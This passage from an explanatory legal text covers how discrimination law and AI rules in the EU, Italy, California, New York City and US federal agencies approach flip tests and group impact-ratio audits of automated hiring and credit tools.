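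In practice, rejected applicants seldom have access to the model, but data protection law may help. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation, and suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is close to a flip test, but the case was not about discrimination, and the judgment gives applicants no general right to run the model.

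Claimants can also challenge an algorithm through its rules. An Italian court found in 2020 that a food delivery platform discriminated indirectly when its algorithm lowered riders' rankings for missed sessions without allowing for reasons such as strikes. *The case study of a food delivery platform's reputational-ranking algorithm* notes that the platform did make an exception for accidents at work, using a simulation so that injured riders would not lose points. In effect, the platform built an adjusted comparator only for those riders. The court concluded that ignoring other reasons for absence was a design choice and not a technical limitation.

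California has gone further than most places in linking testing to litigation. Under employment regulations in force since October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim about an automated system. The quality and recency of the testing and the employer's response to the results also matter. The regulations do not prescribe a method, so an employer could offer a flip test, a comparison of rates or both, although a passed flip test would be a weak defense against a claim about unequal rates.

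Equality bodies are also turning their attention to automated systems. Verhaegh reports that Germany's anti-discrimination agency presented on testing for digital discrimination at a training event for its European counterparts.

### What the rules on automated decisions require

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a comparison of groups. An employer may not use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

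Suppose a tool scores equal numbers of men and women, and 55% of the men and 45% of the women score above the overall median. The women's impact ratio is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so the audit may reveal a disadvantage to Black women in particular even if the separate ratios look acceptable.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although the figures might help someone bring a claim under other laws. The law also doesn't require a flip test. A hiring tool could have impact ratios of 1.00 while every decision depended on sex, for example if it chose only men from north of a river and only women from south of it.

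The EU's AI Act classifies systems for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under strict conditions, the Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. These duties do not specify whether to compare individuals or groups, so a developer could use both the flip test and approval rates to look for bias.

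*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed developers' duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Existing discrimination law applies in the meantime.

American proposals for regulating AI have mostly relied on group comparisons. *Algorithmic fairness*, a review of several bills, finds that adverse impact is their common theme. It warns that groups can differ in selection rates, error rates and the accuracy of predictions, and that no algorithm can equalise all of these at once. Developers may therefore be unsure what to equalise if a rule requires "no adverse impact" without naming a measure.

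Federal agencies have moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed them to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact provisions in laws and regulations. That September, the EEOC instructed its staff to close pending disparate impact complaints. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds.

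Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Workers can therefore still bring disparate impact claims themselves, but they have to find and pay for the statistical evidence without the agency's help. The order leaves disparate treatment alone, so a federal investigator is now more likely to take an interest in a failed flip test than in a gap in selection rates.
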